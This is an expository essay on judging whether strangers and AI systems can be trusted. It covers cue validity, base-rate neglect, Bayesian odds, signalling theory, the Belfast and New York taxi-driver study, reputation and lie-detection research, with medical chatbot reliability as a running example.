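# Cues and base rates in judging whether an AI system or a stranger can be trusted

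## How cues and base rates combine in a judgement of trust

A judgement of trust is an estimate of whether a person or machine will do what someone needs. This depends on honesty and competence, which people cannot observe directly, so they rely on cues, which are anything observable that they take as evidence, such as a voice, a badge or a past record. They also rely on some sense of the base rate, which is the share of dishonest or mistaken cases among all cases of that kind, whatever their cues.

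Suppose a man phones a bank customer and says that he works for the bank, that someone is emptying the account, and that the money must be moved somewhere safe within the hour. The phone displays the bank's real number, but the technology columnist Knutsson warns that this happens in scam calls too. The subject of the call isn't suspicious in itself either, because customers are used to genuine fraud texts from their banks, according to a government fraud researcher quoted by AARP, the American association for older people. The request to move the money is suspicious, because *Bank Impersonation Scams*, an alert issued in July 2026 by the FCC, the US communications regulator, states that banks never call or text to ask a customer to move money in order to protect it.

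A woman of sixty might ask a chatbot whether the tightness in her chest needs a doctor and get a calm, well-organised answer within seconds. Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 574 Americans aged 50 and over for *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* and found that 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information, though they recruited online, where such users are probably easier to find. The risk to this woman is that the advice is wrong, not that someone is after her savings.

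### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean several things. Trustworthiness is the extent to which a person or system will do what someone relying on it needs. Trust is the expectation that they will. Reliance is an act, such as transferring the money or skipping the visit to the doctor, whatever the person feels while doing it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something important, a definition many psychologists still use. This willingness falls between the expectation and the act. Only the expectation can be accurate or inaccurate, so it is the part that matters when the question is about evidence.

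People's expectations and actions can differ. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe people who report that they trust an AI system and then do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much in response to either, which a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

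Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a chatbot, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because genuine trust requires good will or a sense of obligation in the other party and software has neither. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things to trust whether or not the philosophers are right. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The objection also has little force if trust means only an expectation, since a person can expect a chair to hold, and be wrong.

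Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into three parts: ability, which is skill in a specific domain; benevolence, which is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit; and integrity, which is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. They use a potential mentor at work as an example. A mentor with high integrity may know too little to help. One with integrity and great ability may have no attachment to the junior colleague, and may put the company first when the colleague confesses to mistakes. One who is fond of the colleague but lacks ability can seriously damage the colleague's career. Benevolence and integrity together are roughly what people mean by honesty, and ability is competence.

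The question about the bank caller is whether he is honest, and if he is a fraud, his competence only makes things worse. The first question about the chatbot is whether it is competent, although Everett and colleagues point out that an AI system can be both highly capable and deceptive. Competence at one task also does not guarantee competence at another. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with 1,298 participants, tested three 2024-generation language models on ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases but the right course of action in only 56.3%. A user's experience of such a chatbot naming illnesses correctly would therefore have been little reason to follow its advice on whether to go to hospital.

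### Brunswik's lens and its application to AI

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a way to describe judgements about things nobody can observe directly. The judge estimates a hidden trait from a set of cues, which act like a lens between the trait and the estimate. Each cue has a validity, which is how strongly it is actually associated with the trait, and a weight, which is how much the judge relies on it. In an example from *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes may conclude that the person is extraverted. That judgement will be right to the extent that extraverts really do talk and dress like that.

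In the usual mathematical version, a judge's accuracy (the correlation between the estimates and the truth) is approximately a product of three correlations:

accuracy ≈ how well the cues predict the trait × how closely the judge's weights match the true ones × how consistently the judge applies them

The approximation leaves out anything a judge picks up beyond a weighted sum of the listed cues. No correlation exceeds 1, so weak cues limit accuracy. If the best possible weighting of the cues correlates with honesty at 0.3, even a judge who applies those weights with perfect consistency can reach only 0.3.

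A poor judge of character may be using the wrong cues or may have no good cues to use, and the remedies differ. People are bad at detecting lies, and *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses built on the lens model, attributes this mostly to weak cues. The weights people intuitively give to cues closely match the true ones, but liars and truth-tellers behave too much alike.

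Schlicker and colleagues apply the lens model to machines in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. For a person to judge an AI system accurately, a cue must be relevant, meaning that it correlates with the system's actual trustworthiness, and it must be available. The person must then detect it and use it, which means interpreting it correctly and giving it proper weight. Test results on the task at hand are relevant. A human-like manner tends to raise trust but need not be relevant, because a designer can give one to any system, good or bad. The quality of the training data is relevant but often unavailable. If a company publishes it behind a link that hardly anyone notices, it is available, but most people don't detect it. People who see the results of large-scale testing seem to give them less weight than a handful of their own experiences with the system.

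The number on the phone screen fails at the first step, relevance. It is available, and the customer detects it and uses it, but it has little relevance once fraudsters can display it too. For the woman with the chatbot, the relevant cue is not available in the chat window. She needs the error rate on questions like hers, which is at best in a test report elsewhere.

Trustworthiness in this model also depends on who is relying on the system. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer classifier that is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If two patients both require 90% accuracy, the classifier is trustworthy for the one with light skin but not for the one with dark skin. Many cues are also second-hand, such as a certificate or a colleague's praise. These save effort, but they reflect the standards and mistakes of whoever issued them, and sometimes deliberate deception.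 Schlicker and colleagues cite the fraudulent data in Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example. The model is a conceptual proposal and was not tested in an experiment, but it is useful for locating where a particular judgement went wrong.

### Bayes' rule and the neglect of base rates

The lens gives the base rate no place of its own. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, does. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

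odds of dishonesty after the cue = odds of dishonesty before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the cue appears in dishonest cases divided by its rate in honest ones. A cue with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both, so it doesn't help tell them apart, however striking it looks.

In an invented example, a warning sign such as a caller's insistence on secrecy appears in 80% of dishonest callers and 20% of honest ones, so its likelihood ratio is 4. If half of all callers are dishonest, the sign raises the odds of dishonesty from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, an 80% chance that the caller is dishonest. If only 5% are dishonest, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, a chance of about 17%. Counting callers gives the same result for the 5% case. Of 1,000 callers, 50 are dishonest and 40 of those show the sign, while 950 are honest and 190 of those show it. So 40 of the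 230 callers who show the sign are dishonest.

| Share dishonest beforehand | Chance of dishonesty if the sign is absent | If the sign is present | If two independent signs of this strength are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 94% |
| 20% | 6% | 50% | 80% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 17% | 46% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 4% | 14% |

The last column is correct only if the two signs are independent among honest callers and among dishonest ones. If a script makes a caller both secretive and hurried, the signs are not independent, and the second adds less evidence. The base rate also depends on whether it is taken from all callers or only from those who call unprompted about money, and fraud statistics are relevant to that choice.

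Base rates also affect cue validity when it is measured as a correlation. The same sign, shown by 80% of dishonest callers and 20% of honest ones, correlates with dishonesty at 0.60 when half the callers are dishonest and at about 0.31 when 5% are. A cue that performs well in a laboratory with equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers will look weaker outside it, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

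People often give the base rate too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a man whose hobbies included carpentry and mathematical puzzles and asked participants how likely he was to be an engineer. Some read that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others read that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, but their answers hardly differed. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a rerun in which the neglect was milder. The average answer was 52% with 30 engineers and 68% with 70. By Bayes' rule, someone who answers 52% for the first group should answer about 86% for the second, so the average rose by roughly half as much as it should have.

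The error often comes from confusing how often the sign appears when someone is lying with how often someone is lying when the sign appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example, in which a mammogram catches 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. At a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but some physicians make the same mistake and answer 80%. In the paper's experiment, 46 people tried to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart with an AI aid. When the aid's training data contained too many dengue cases, participants were worse at judging when to rely on it, and its skew and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The study is small, but the mechanism is plausible.

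Researchers still disagree about how general base-rate neglect is. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, point out that almost all the evidence comes from problems with extreme base rates. That limit may matter less for judgements of trust, because the base rate is extreme wherever dishonesty is rare. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, describes a related error in which people find a common cue more telling than a rare cue of equal predictive value, because they see the common cue and the outcome together more often. A user who has seen many confident chatbot answers turn out right could overrate confidence in this way.

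### When to act on the estimate

A probability does not settle what to do. In the early 1980s the sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, compared the decision to trust with a bet. Let P be the probability that the other party is trustworthy, G the gain if they are, and L the loss if they are not. For someone indifferent to risk as such, the rule is to trust when

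P / (1 − P) > L / G

In Coleman's main example, a Norwegian shipowner rang the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship. The manager arranged it in minutes, with no contract. He knew exactly how much the bank could lose and had a vaguer idea of how much future business it could gain. The main unknown was P, the probability that the shipowner was trustworthy, and the manager said that he made his living by gathering information about it.

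The same belief can justify different acts. Suppose 5% of sellers in an online market are dishonest, and a buyer has seen the warning sign in one seller, so the odds that he is honest are 19 to 4, or 4.75. He offers a book for £5 that is worth £10 to her. She stands to lose £5 or gain £5, and she should buy because the ratio of loss to gain, 1, is lower than the odds. Her expected gain is about £3.26. He also offers a used car at £200 below the dealer's price, and wants a £2,000 deposit by bank transfer. Her possible loss is now 10 times her possible gain, which exceeds the odds, and on average she would lose about £183 by paying. She needs to be 50% sure that he is honest to buy the book, and 91% sure to pay the deposit.

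The rule also applies to competence. A chatbot that is right 19 times in 23 is good enough for choosing a throat lozenge, but not nearly good enough for deciding to stay at home with a tight chest, because a wrong answer may be fatal and a correct one only saves a trip.

James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, rightly objects that Coleman's rule leaves out the alternatives to trusting, above all checking. A check that showed for certain whether the seller was honest would be worth up to about £165 to the buyer for the car, and 87 pence for the book. For the man who says he is from the bank, the FCC advises hanging up and calling the number on the card or account statement. This takes a few minutes, which is minor compared with the possible loss of everything in the account, and it requires no skill at reading voices.

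People also depart from the rule by wanting better odds than it requires, especially when another person decides the outcome. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *How to explain risky choices in trust games*, describe an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, who offered participants a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. The gamble breaks even at a 2 in 7 chance of winning, or 29%. On average, participants wanted at least a 37% chance when a lottery decided the outcome, and substantially more when another person did. Some of people's caution towards strangers may therefore be a dislike of betrayal and have little to do with how likely they think it is.

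### What each kind of evidence can measure

Laboratory tests, in which the experimenters know who is lying, can measure cue validity and the weight judges give each cue. They cannot supply a base rate, because the experimenters choose the share of liars. Diaries, money games and field experiments provide evidence of how often people are honest, each in its own setting. Fraud statistics count reports, so they do not provide a base rate either. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) put reported losses to imposter scams at $3.5 billion for 2025, but that total does not show what share of calls claiming to be from a bank are false. In experiments on alarms and decision aids, researchers can set the machine's accuracy and observe whether people rely on it more when it is more accurate.

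Different ways of measuring whether medical chatbots can be trusted give very different results. Surveys measure how much people trust them, and in one cited by *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), 63% of Americans considered AI-generated health information at least somewhat reliable. The randomised study measured what happens when people use the tool. Participants identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the same models working alone identified them in 94.9%. Benchmarks measure a model under a particular test format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that three fifths of the models' free-text answers were conditional plans, which a single category label represents badly, and that a clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. Logs of real conversations come closest to ordinary use, but the error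 rate depends on which conversations are counted. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 61 of 128 conversations contained incorrect or harmful advice, but the researchers had already coded all 128 as risky.

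## Why some signs of honesty are hard to fake

Judging honesty, like forecasting the weather, means inferring something hidden from visible cues. But people, unlike the weather, care what others conclude about them and can change many of the cues they show. A dishonest person therefore has good reason to show the same cues as an honest one.

In 2001 the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta built a theory of trust around the problem of faked signs (their word for cues). Honesty is one of the hidden qualities that can make someone trustworthy in a given situation. Laziness can be another, if the crime would take some effort. An impostor gains by copying the signs of these qualities, so anyone deciding whether to trust someone has to judge whether the signs are genuine, as well as what they would mean if they were.

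In Coleman's story of the Hambros loan, a trainee who watched the manager take the call asked how the manager could be sure he had spoken to the shipowner, since a voice is easy to imitate over the phone. Gambetta and his fellow sociologist Heather Hamill note that Coleman doesn't pursue this question, which they take as their starting point in *Streetwise*. The manager had good evidence about the shipowner because he knew him personally, but that evidence didn't apply to a man imitating him.

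### The condition for a reliable sign

Signalling theory's explanation comes from work in the 1970s. In a Social Science Bites podcast interview, *Diego Gambetta on Signaling Theory* (2021), Gambetta credits the economist Michael Spence and the animal behaviourist Amotz Zahavi, who arrived at similar ideas at about the same time. Spence asked how an employer can tell which applicants will be productive. A degree can be a sign of productivity, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as productive people find the degree easier to get. Zahavi asked why male animals carry extravagant ornaments such as the peacock's tail, and proposed that a weak male could not survive carrying one.

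For trust, the condition has two parts. A sign is perfectly reliable if

benefit of being trusted > cost of the sign to an honest person

benefit of being trusted < cost of the sign to an impostor

Suppose that being trusted is worth $100 to anyone, and that a certain sign costs an honest person $20 and an impostor $150. An honest person gains $80 by showing the sign, but an impostor would lose $50, so only honest people show it. Anyone who sees the sign can therefore trust the person showing it.

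Then somebody starts selling good forgeries, and the impostor's cost falls to 10. He now gains 90 by showing the sign, which is more than the honest person gains. Everyone shows it, so its likelihood ratio falls to 1 and it becomes useless. Honest people may still have to pay their 20, because a person without the sign would look worse than everyone else. AI, like any technology that makes copying cheaper, can have this effect.

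The cost of faking a sign includes the risk of being punished for it. If a forged badge costs 10 to make and brings a 28% chance of a fine of 500, the fine adds 140 on average, for a total of 150. That is enough to deter an impostor who stands to gain 100, but not one who stands to gain 1,000. For the same reason, a letter of reference might be good enough for a small loan but not for a large one.

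Zahavi went further and held that signals are honest because they are costly to the honest sender, a claim known as the handicap principle. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call this an error that became a scientific principle. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that, in its models, the cost to honest signallers does not affect whether honest signalling is stable, and the signal can even benefit them. In the invented example, if the honest person's cost falls from 20 to zero, impostors still stay away because their own cost is still 150. A middle-aged woman hailing a taxi shows her age and sex at no cost, and a young man would find it very hard to imitate her.

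### When some impostors copy the sign

Most signs fall between perfectly reliable and useless, because some impostors can copy them more easily than others. Suppose 5% of people are impostors, and 90% of honest people and 10% of impostors show a sign. Of 1,000 people, 855 honest ones and 5 impostors show it, so someone showing it has about a 0.6% chance of being an impostor. If 80% of impostors learn to copy it, that chance rises to about 4.5% (40 in 895), almost the same as the 5% among all people.

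People who lack a sign also look more suspicious when the sign is a good one. In the first case, 95 honest people and 45 impostors lack it, so 32% of the people without the sign are impostors. The other 68% are honest people who fall under the same suspicion.

People need more reliable signs in dangerous places, where impostors are more common. If 30% of people are impostors and only 10% of impostors copy the good version of the sign, someone who shows it still has a 4.5% chance of being an impostor. Gambetta and Hamill expected people in such places to look for clusters of signs, since an impostor would have to copy them all.

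The number of impostors also depends on how hard people look for them. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models this as a game between impostors and their targets, and finds that the targets' preferences determine how much mimicry there is. Suppose a check that always works costs $2, and catching an impostor saves $100. Checking is worthwhile once more than 2% of the people showing the sign are impostors. The share settles near 2% because people check when it is higher, which drives impostors away, and stop checking when it is lower, which lets them return. If impostors stand to gain more, people must check more often to deter them, but the share stays near 2%. Real people adjust more slowly than players in a model, but the base rate of dishonesty still depends partly on how carefully people have been checking.

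### Taxi drivers in Belfast and New York

Gambetta and Hamill looked for this kind of reasoning among taxi drivers in New York and Belfast, for whom misjudging a passenger could be fatal. A 1996 official estimate put American taxi drivers' risk of being murdered at work at 60 times the average worker's. New York's livery cabs, which passengers mostly order by phone, lost at least 250 drivers to murder between 1990 and May 2002. In Belfast, the main fear was sectarian attack. Attackers had killed 17 drivers there since 1972, most of them Catholics, and on the day of his interview one man received a police letter warning that he was on a loyalist death squad's list. Yet a driver who refused every stranger would earn nothing, and a New York driver could meet 20 to 25 new passengers in a day.

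The two researchers spent 20 weeks in Belfast in 2001. They interviewed 45 drivers and dispatchers, sat in dispatch offices and rode along with five drivers at work. They also spoke to 50 customers, including ten who looked like trouble, as well as ten people who had run off without paying and three robbers who had posed as good customers. Their interviews with 63 drivers in New York went less well because many drivers were suspicious or spoke little English. Only 32 of the 45 interviews with Hispanic drivers were good enough to analyse. The researchers reached no one in either city who had been arrested for attacking a driver, so most of what they report about the worst impostors comes from drivers and newspapers.

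Möllering (2006), who reviewed the book, lists the preferences drivers described. They preferred older passengers to younger ones, women to men, white people to Black people, one passenger to several, and people who looked wealthy to people who looked poor. They also preferred people they knew to strangers, and callers to people who hailed them on the street. They liked passengers who were calm and absorbed in their own affairs, and were wary of inquisitive ones. In Belfast, Catholic and Protestant drivers each preferred passengers of their own religion. Some signs made sense only locally. Belfast drivers were suspicious of a sober man on a Saturday night, and teenage girls were among the passengers New York drivers dreaded most.

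Much as the theory predicts, a smile, a business suit or a Jewish skullcap did not reassure drivers on its own, according to Gambetta and Hamill, because any criminal could put one on. The suit became persuasive at a business address, and the skullcap outside a synagogue, because a robber can easily buy a suit but has more trouble arranging to come out of the right building at the right time.

When drivers could not judge passengers by their looks, they probed further, either before letting them in or during the ride. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast look alike, so a driver might learn more from the destination. One driver said he knew a passenger's religion as soon as the man named a particular club. Drivers also used their knowledge of the city's districts to question passengers they suspected. A dispatcher working in an unfamiliar area read addresses out to her drivers and asked which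 were safe. Drivers could give themselves away too, since one who had to ask for directions risked showing that he came from the other side.

Honest passengers whose appearance made taxi drivers wary had to work harder to get a ride. Lawrence Otis Graham, a Black academic, bought the *Wall Street Journal* and waved it to get taxis to stop. A robber can also buy a newspaper, so it is weak evidence of honesty, but once a driver stops, the passenger has a chance to offer better evidence.

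Drivers could not depend entirely on any sign. They generally preferred customers who phoned, but in December 2000 killers lured the Belfast driver Trevor Kell with a bogus call and shot him dead. Drivers therefore also took precautions in case they misjudged someone. In Belfast many adopted a tough manner to deter attackers, while New York drivers carried little cash and gave robbers what they asked for. Carrying little cash now protects drivers less than it did. Harfmann (2025), in *Rideshare drivers are raising awareness about a string of robberies*, reports that thieves in New York take a driver's phone and make him send money through payment apps. A drivers' federation counted 22 such thefts in eight weeks, and one driver lost $7,000.

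### How far the taxi study can be trusted

Nobody measured how often the drivers were right. Gambetta and Hamill say that their method does not allow a proper scientific test, because they could not control what drivers saw. They considered showing drivers photographs of possible passengers, but a driver would also want to know the time of night and whether there was a football match on. They also considered a game played for money, but decided that it would not draw on what drivers know about their own streets. The study is good evidence of how drivers explain their choices, but weaker evidence of how they make them.

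A driver who picks up a robber discovers his mistake, but a driver who refuses an honest man never learns that the man was honest, and he can go on refusing people like him for decades. Other drivers with the same belief cannot correct him. Gambetta and Hamill therefore expected false beliefs about danger to last longer than false beliefs about safety. Some beliefs about signs had no basis, such as the common belief in Northern Ireland that Catholics' eyes are set closer together.

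This problem is most serious when the sign is membership of a group. In the interview with Social Science Bites, Gambetta says that even Black taxi drivers in New York would not pick up young Black people, who would have found it too difficult and complicated to prove their good faith. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns in its guidance on taxi robbery that too little is known about robbers to identify them easily, so screening passengers can lead to racial bias.

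Even an accurate belief about a group can justify very little. Suppose one passenger in 1,000 is a robber in one group and three in 1,000 in another. The second group is three times as risky, but a driver who refuses everyone in it turns away 997 honest people for every three robbers. Under Coleman's rule, he might still be right to refuse, because he could lose his life and stands to gain only a fare. But the rule doesn't account for the losses of the honest people he turns away.

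Möllering's main complaint is that the book's theory treats trust too narrowly, as a rational choice based on reading signs, when the drivers themselves spoke of gut feelings and of trying not to think about certain risks. He thinks trust begins where prediction is no longer possible, and that the interesting question is how drivers manage to go to work when the signs are inconclusive. This is partly a disagreement about what "trust" means. If trust is an expectation, a driver can still trust on inconclusive signs, because they change the odds and he can act on those. But a theory of signs does not explain how someone lives with the remaining risk, and Möllering is right that the drivers had a good deal to say about that.

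He also points out an earlier study that the book overlooks. In the 1960s the sociologist James Henslin became a taxi driver in St Louis and found that drivers there judged passengers by sex, age, ethnicity, neighbourhood and sobriety. Henslin worked from a different theory, which treats social life as a kind of performance, so the list of signs is poor evidence for signalling theory in particular. The drivers' indifference to smiles and suits is better evidence, because signalling theory specifically predicts it.

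Harman, in *Sharing the knowledge*, reasonably doubts that all the drivers' stories were true. The book discusses the industry's paramilitary links at some length, and seven of the drivers interviewed had been in prison for paramilitary-related incidents, so he is wrong to complain that it ignores the gangs that controlled Belfast's black cabs or took protection money from them. More usefully, he suggests that passengers and drivers behaved well because they feared a beating from the gangs. That fear did not prevent the deaths of 17 drivers, but if he is right, it produced some of the safety that drivers credited to their own judgement.

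### Reputation as a sign

A known history is often the best sign available. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) defines a reputation as a set of evaluations of someone's qualities that people form by dealing with them, watching them and hearing gossip. These evaluations concern competence as well as honesty. A good reputation is hard to fake because the obvious way to get one is to behave well for a long time. It is good evidence only if people can recognise its owner, the reports behind it are honest, and the owner has future prospects worth protecting.

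Suppose each honest deal earns someone 10, while cheating earns 20 and ends the relationship. If δ is the chance of another deal after each honest one, staying honest earns 10 / (1 − δ) on average. That is more than 20 when δ is above one half. If cheating earned 100 instead, δ would have to exceed 0.9. A long record of honesty with small sums is therefore weak evidence that someone will be honest with a large one.

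Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, tested this with 172 people in Oxford, using those payoffs. Some of the people to be trusted would play only once with each partner, while others could expect three rounds on average if both sides cooperated. Those who could expect more rounds honoured their partner's trust 82% to 93% of the time, compared with 33% to 41% for those who would play only once. The partners could not see which group the other player was in.

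The participants could also buy a card to send to their partner before play began. The card did nothing, but the partner could see its price, and a selfish person with only one round to play would lose money on any card costing more than 15. As the theory predicts, people with more rounds to play spent more on cards, and partners trusted people more when they spent more. Yet the cards did not raise the overall level of trust, and they lowered it when half the participants had more rounds to play. People who sent cheap cards were trusted less than people had been when there were no cards. Experiments in Russia and Switzerland also found no overall gain in trust. Przepiorka and Diekmann attribute this to the fact that many people with only one round to play were honest anyway, so partners already had reason to trust them. Where most people are fairly honest, a new way of proving honesty can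 reduce trust in those who don't use it by more than it raises trust in those who do.

Acquaintances are easier to judge than strangers for three reasons. People recognise an acquaintance by face, which is much harder to copy than a signature or a voice on the phone. They have seen some of the acquaintance's past behaviour and can ask mutual friends about the rest. The acquaintance also expects to meet them again, and would lose more than one relationship by cheating. A stranger may be just as honest but has no easy way to show it. Acquaintances can still betray people, particularly when they plan to leave town or an unusually large sum of money is at stake.

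Institutions can make it harder for strangers to fake signs of honesty. A thief posing as a New York yellow cab driver would have to steal a cab. Other drivers would soon be looking for its licence number, and his face would not match the photograph on display. In Derry, where more than two thirds of the 1,500 taxis were illegal in 2001, a taxi association proposed a shared logo with one number for the firm and another for the driver. The numbers matter more than the logo because they let a passenger connect a bad ride to a particular person. A reputation is of little use if its owner can shed it, or if something else can take over the name, as when a company replaces an AI model without renaming it.

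### How people game gossip and ratings

Through gossip, people learn the reputation of someone they have never met, but a false story is as easy to tell as a true one. By the reliability condition, gossip alone should therefore be poor evidence. Giardini and colleagues note that most formal models of reputation avoid this problem by assuming that reports are as accurate as direct experience. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* reports an experiment with that result, which suggests that the assumption matters a great deal.

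Some things do make lying risky. Gossip is an easy way to punish a cheat, as *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* describes, but the speaker runs a risk if the target finds out who talked. That risk discourages malicious stories, but also some true ones. Listeners can also allow for a speaker's motives and ask someone else. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* examines such cross-checking and the social bonds between people who gossip. Checking with a second person helps only if that person knows something independently, so three colleagues who heard the same rumour from the same man count as one source.

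Online ratings pass on what buyers say about a seller, but the seller can manipulate them in several ways. The simplest is to write the reviews himself. A website can make this harder by accepting reviews only from people who have bought something, but a seller who buys from himself gets the price back and loses only the website's commission. At a 10% commission, each false review of a £100 item costs him £10. If 20 false reviews bring in a dishonest profit of £1,000, he has spent only £200 to get it. The ratings are then not a reliable sign of honesty, because faking them costs less than it earns.

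A dishonest seller can earn a good rating honestly by selling cheap books for a year, then use it to collect deposits on cars he doesn't own. The rating is misleading even though every review is genuine, because none of the reviews covers a sale in which he had much to gain by cheating. He can then abandon the account and open a new one under another name. If new accounts are free, buyers have good reason to be wary of every newcomer, and honest newcomers have to accept lower prices until they have a sales history.

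## Laboratory tests of reading strangers' faces and behaviour

In a laboratory, psychologists know who is lying, so they can count mistaken judgements, which nobody could do for the taxi drivers. In the standard experiment, they film some people telling the truth and others lying, often about their opinions or something they have just seen. Other people watch the recordings and decide which statements are lies. These judges usually know nothing about the speakers and cannot question them or check what they say.

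Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of such experiments, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each watched 16 strangers speak for a little under a minute. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies. The best group in any study averaged 73% and the worst 31%. Fewer than one group in seven did better than 60%.

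### What a verdict of "lie" is worth

A judge's verdict is a cue, so it has a likelihood ratio. The average judge labels 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, a ratio of about 1.2. If half of all statements are lies, that verdict raises the chance of a lie from 50% to 55%. If 5% are lies, it raises the chance from 5% to 6%. Of 1,000 statements, 50 would then be lies, and the judge would label 24 of them as lies, along with 367 true statements. The invented caller's insistence on secrecy, with a ratio of 4, raised the same 5% to 17%.

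Bond and DePaulo point out that the judges' ability is a larger effect than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. But an effect can show up reliably over thousands of judgements and still be almost no help to someone deciding about one phone call.

Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine, who study communication, showed that accuracy also depends on how many of the statements are lies. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes their formula, which is a weighted average:

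accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

The table applies it to Bond and DePaulo's average judge.

| Share of lies | Accuracy of the average judge | Accuracy of someone who always answers "true" | Chance that a verdict of "lie" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48% | 5% | 96% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 5% | 61% | 95% | 6% |

The judge's accuracy rises as lies become rarer, but only because people judge true statements correctly more often than lies. Where 5% of statements are lies, the judge would be right far more often by believing everybody. The formula also assumes people are equally suspicious everywhere. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, and add that liars who can choose where to lie should pick places where people are trusting.

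Of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis, 343 saw exactly as many lies as truths. Levine's *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) returns to these data to examine what that even split implies about truth bias, the tendency to judge more statements honest than the evidence or the true mix warrants. The judges believed about 56% of the statements when 50% were true, which is a slight truth bias. If only 5% of the statements were lies, the same judges would call 39% of them lies, which is far too suspicious. Most everyday statements are probably honest, so the laboratory figure could be wrong even about the direction of the bias.

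It could also be wrong because the experimenters require judges to give a verdict. In conversation, people accept most of what they hear without asking whether it is true. When the speaker was talking to the judge, the share of "true" verdicts rose to about 65%. Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare two accounts of how people reach these judgments. In one, people weigh whatever information seems diagnostic, much as Bayes' rule requires. In the other, Levine's own, they presume honesty until something makes them suspicious.

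### Wrong cues or weak cues

Across 32 studies, liars and truth-tellers made almost exactly the same amount of eye contact. Yet in a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about lying in 51 of them was that liars look away. An obvious explanation for the 54% is therefore that people look for the wrong things.

Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond tested that explanation in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*. They calculated how each of 66 behaviours and impressions, drawn from 153 groups of speakers, correlated with being taken for a liar, rather than asking judges what they looked for. Eye contact hardly mattered (−0.15), although people in surveys say it does. Judges tended to disbelieve speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). The cues judges used overlapped well with the real cues to lying, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two separate analyses. For example, liars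 give fewer details (−0.20), and judges distrust statements with few details (−0.37), if anything too strongly. People's intuitions about lying are therefore more accurate than their stated beliefs, and they fail to catch liars mainly because the real cues are weak.

Bella DePaulo and her colleagues measured how little in 2003, in a review of 158 possible cues from 120 samples. Most had no clear connection with lying. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, lists the 26 that researchers had studied at least ten times, with the size of each difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people vary:

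| Cue | Number of studies | Difference between lies and truths |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | 24 | −0.30 |
| Sounding uncertain | 10 | +0.30 |
| Seeming nervous | 16 | +0.27 |
| Pitch of voice | 21 | +0.21 |
| Shifts of posture | 29 | +0.05 |
| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 |

A difference of 0.30 is small. If the amount of detail follows a bell curve among both truths and lies, about 62% of true statements are more detailed than the average lie, but so are half of the lies. Someone who judged an equal mix of truths and lies by detail alone, using the best cutoff, would be right 56% of the time, which is roughly how often people are right when they can use everything they see and hear.

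Another problem with nervousness as a cue is that honest people are nervous too when a lot depends on being believed. Judges watching silent video believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to want to be believed and 47% of those who had one. Bond and DePaulo conclude that people with such a reason look deceptive whether or not they are lying.

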